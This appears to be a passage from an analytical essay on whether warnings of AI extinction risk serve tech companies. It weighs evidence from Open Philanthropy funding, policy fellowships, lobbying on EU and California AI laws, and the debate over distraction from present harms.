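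The best-documented evidence concerns funding. Kessler reports that Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz finances, has given $480 million to causes it labels longtermist. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million. According to Jaiswal's summary, billionaires sympathetic to the bundle have contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to it. This total is hard to reconcile with the smaller figures unless it includes pledges or investments in companies, and an investor in an AI company may only want a profit.

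The money has bought access to policymakers. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The previous month, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, quoting a statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed. These examples show that far-future worries reached people in power, but not that the companies got what they wanted as a result.

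The evidence from lobbying is mixed. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, much as Grba describes. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. But in 2024 the group that had published the extinction statement backed a California bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. The governor vetoed the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Their opposition suggests that warnings of doom do not always serve the companies.

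AlgorithmWatch and Kemper also claim that concern about the far future draws attention away from present problems. AlgorithmWatch argues that treating superintelligence as our destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, planetary limits or corporate accountability. Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders support both kinds of cause. Hoes and Gilardi found no such shift in public concern.

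Neither answer covers how officials and researchers spend their time. Someone could check this by comparing the subjects of hearings, grants and regulators' investigations before and after the warnings of 2023. If attention to extinction grew while work on discrimination or pollution shrank, the critics would have a much stronger case, particularly if that work shrank most where longtermist funders were most active.
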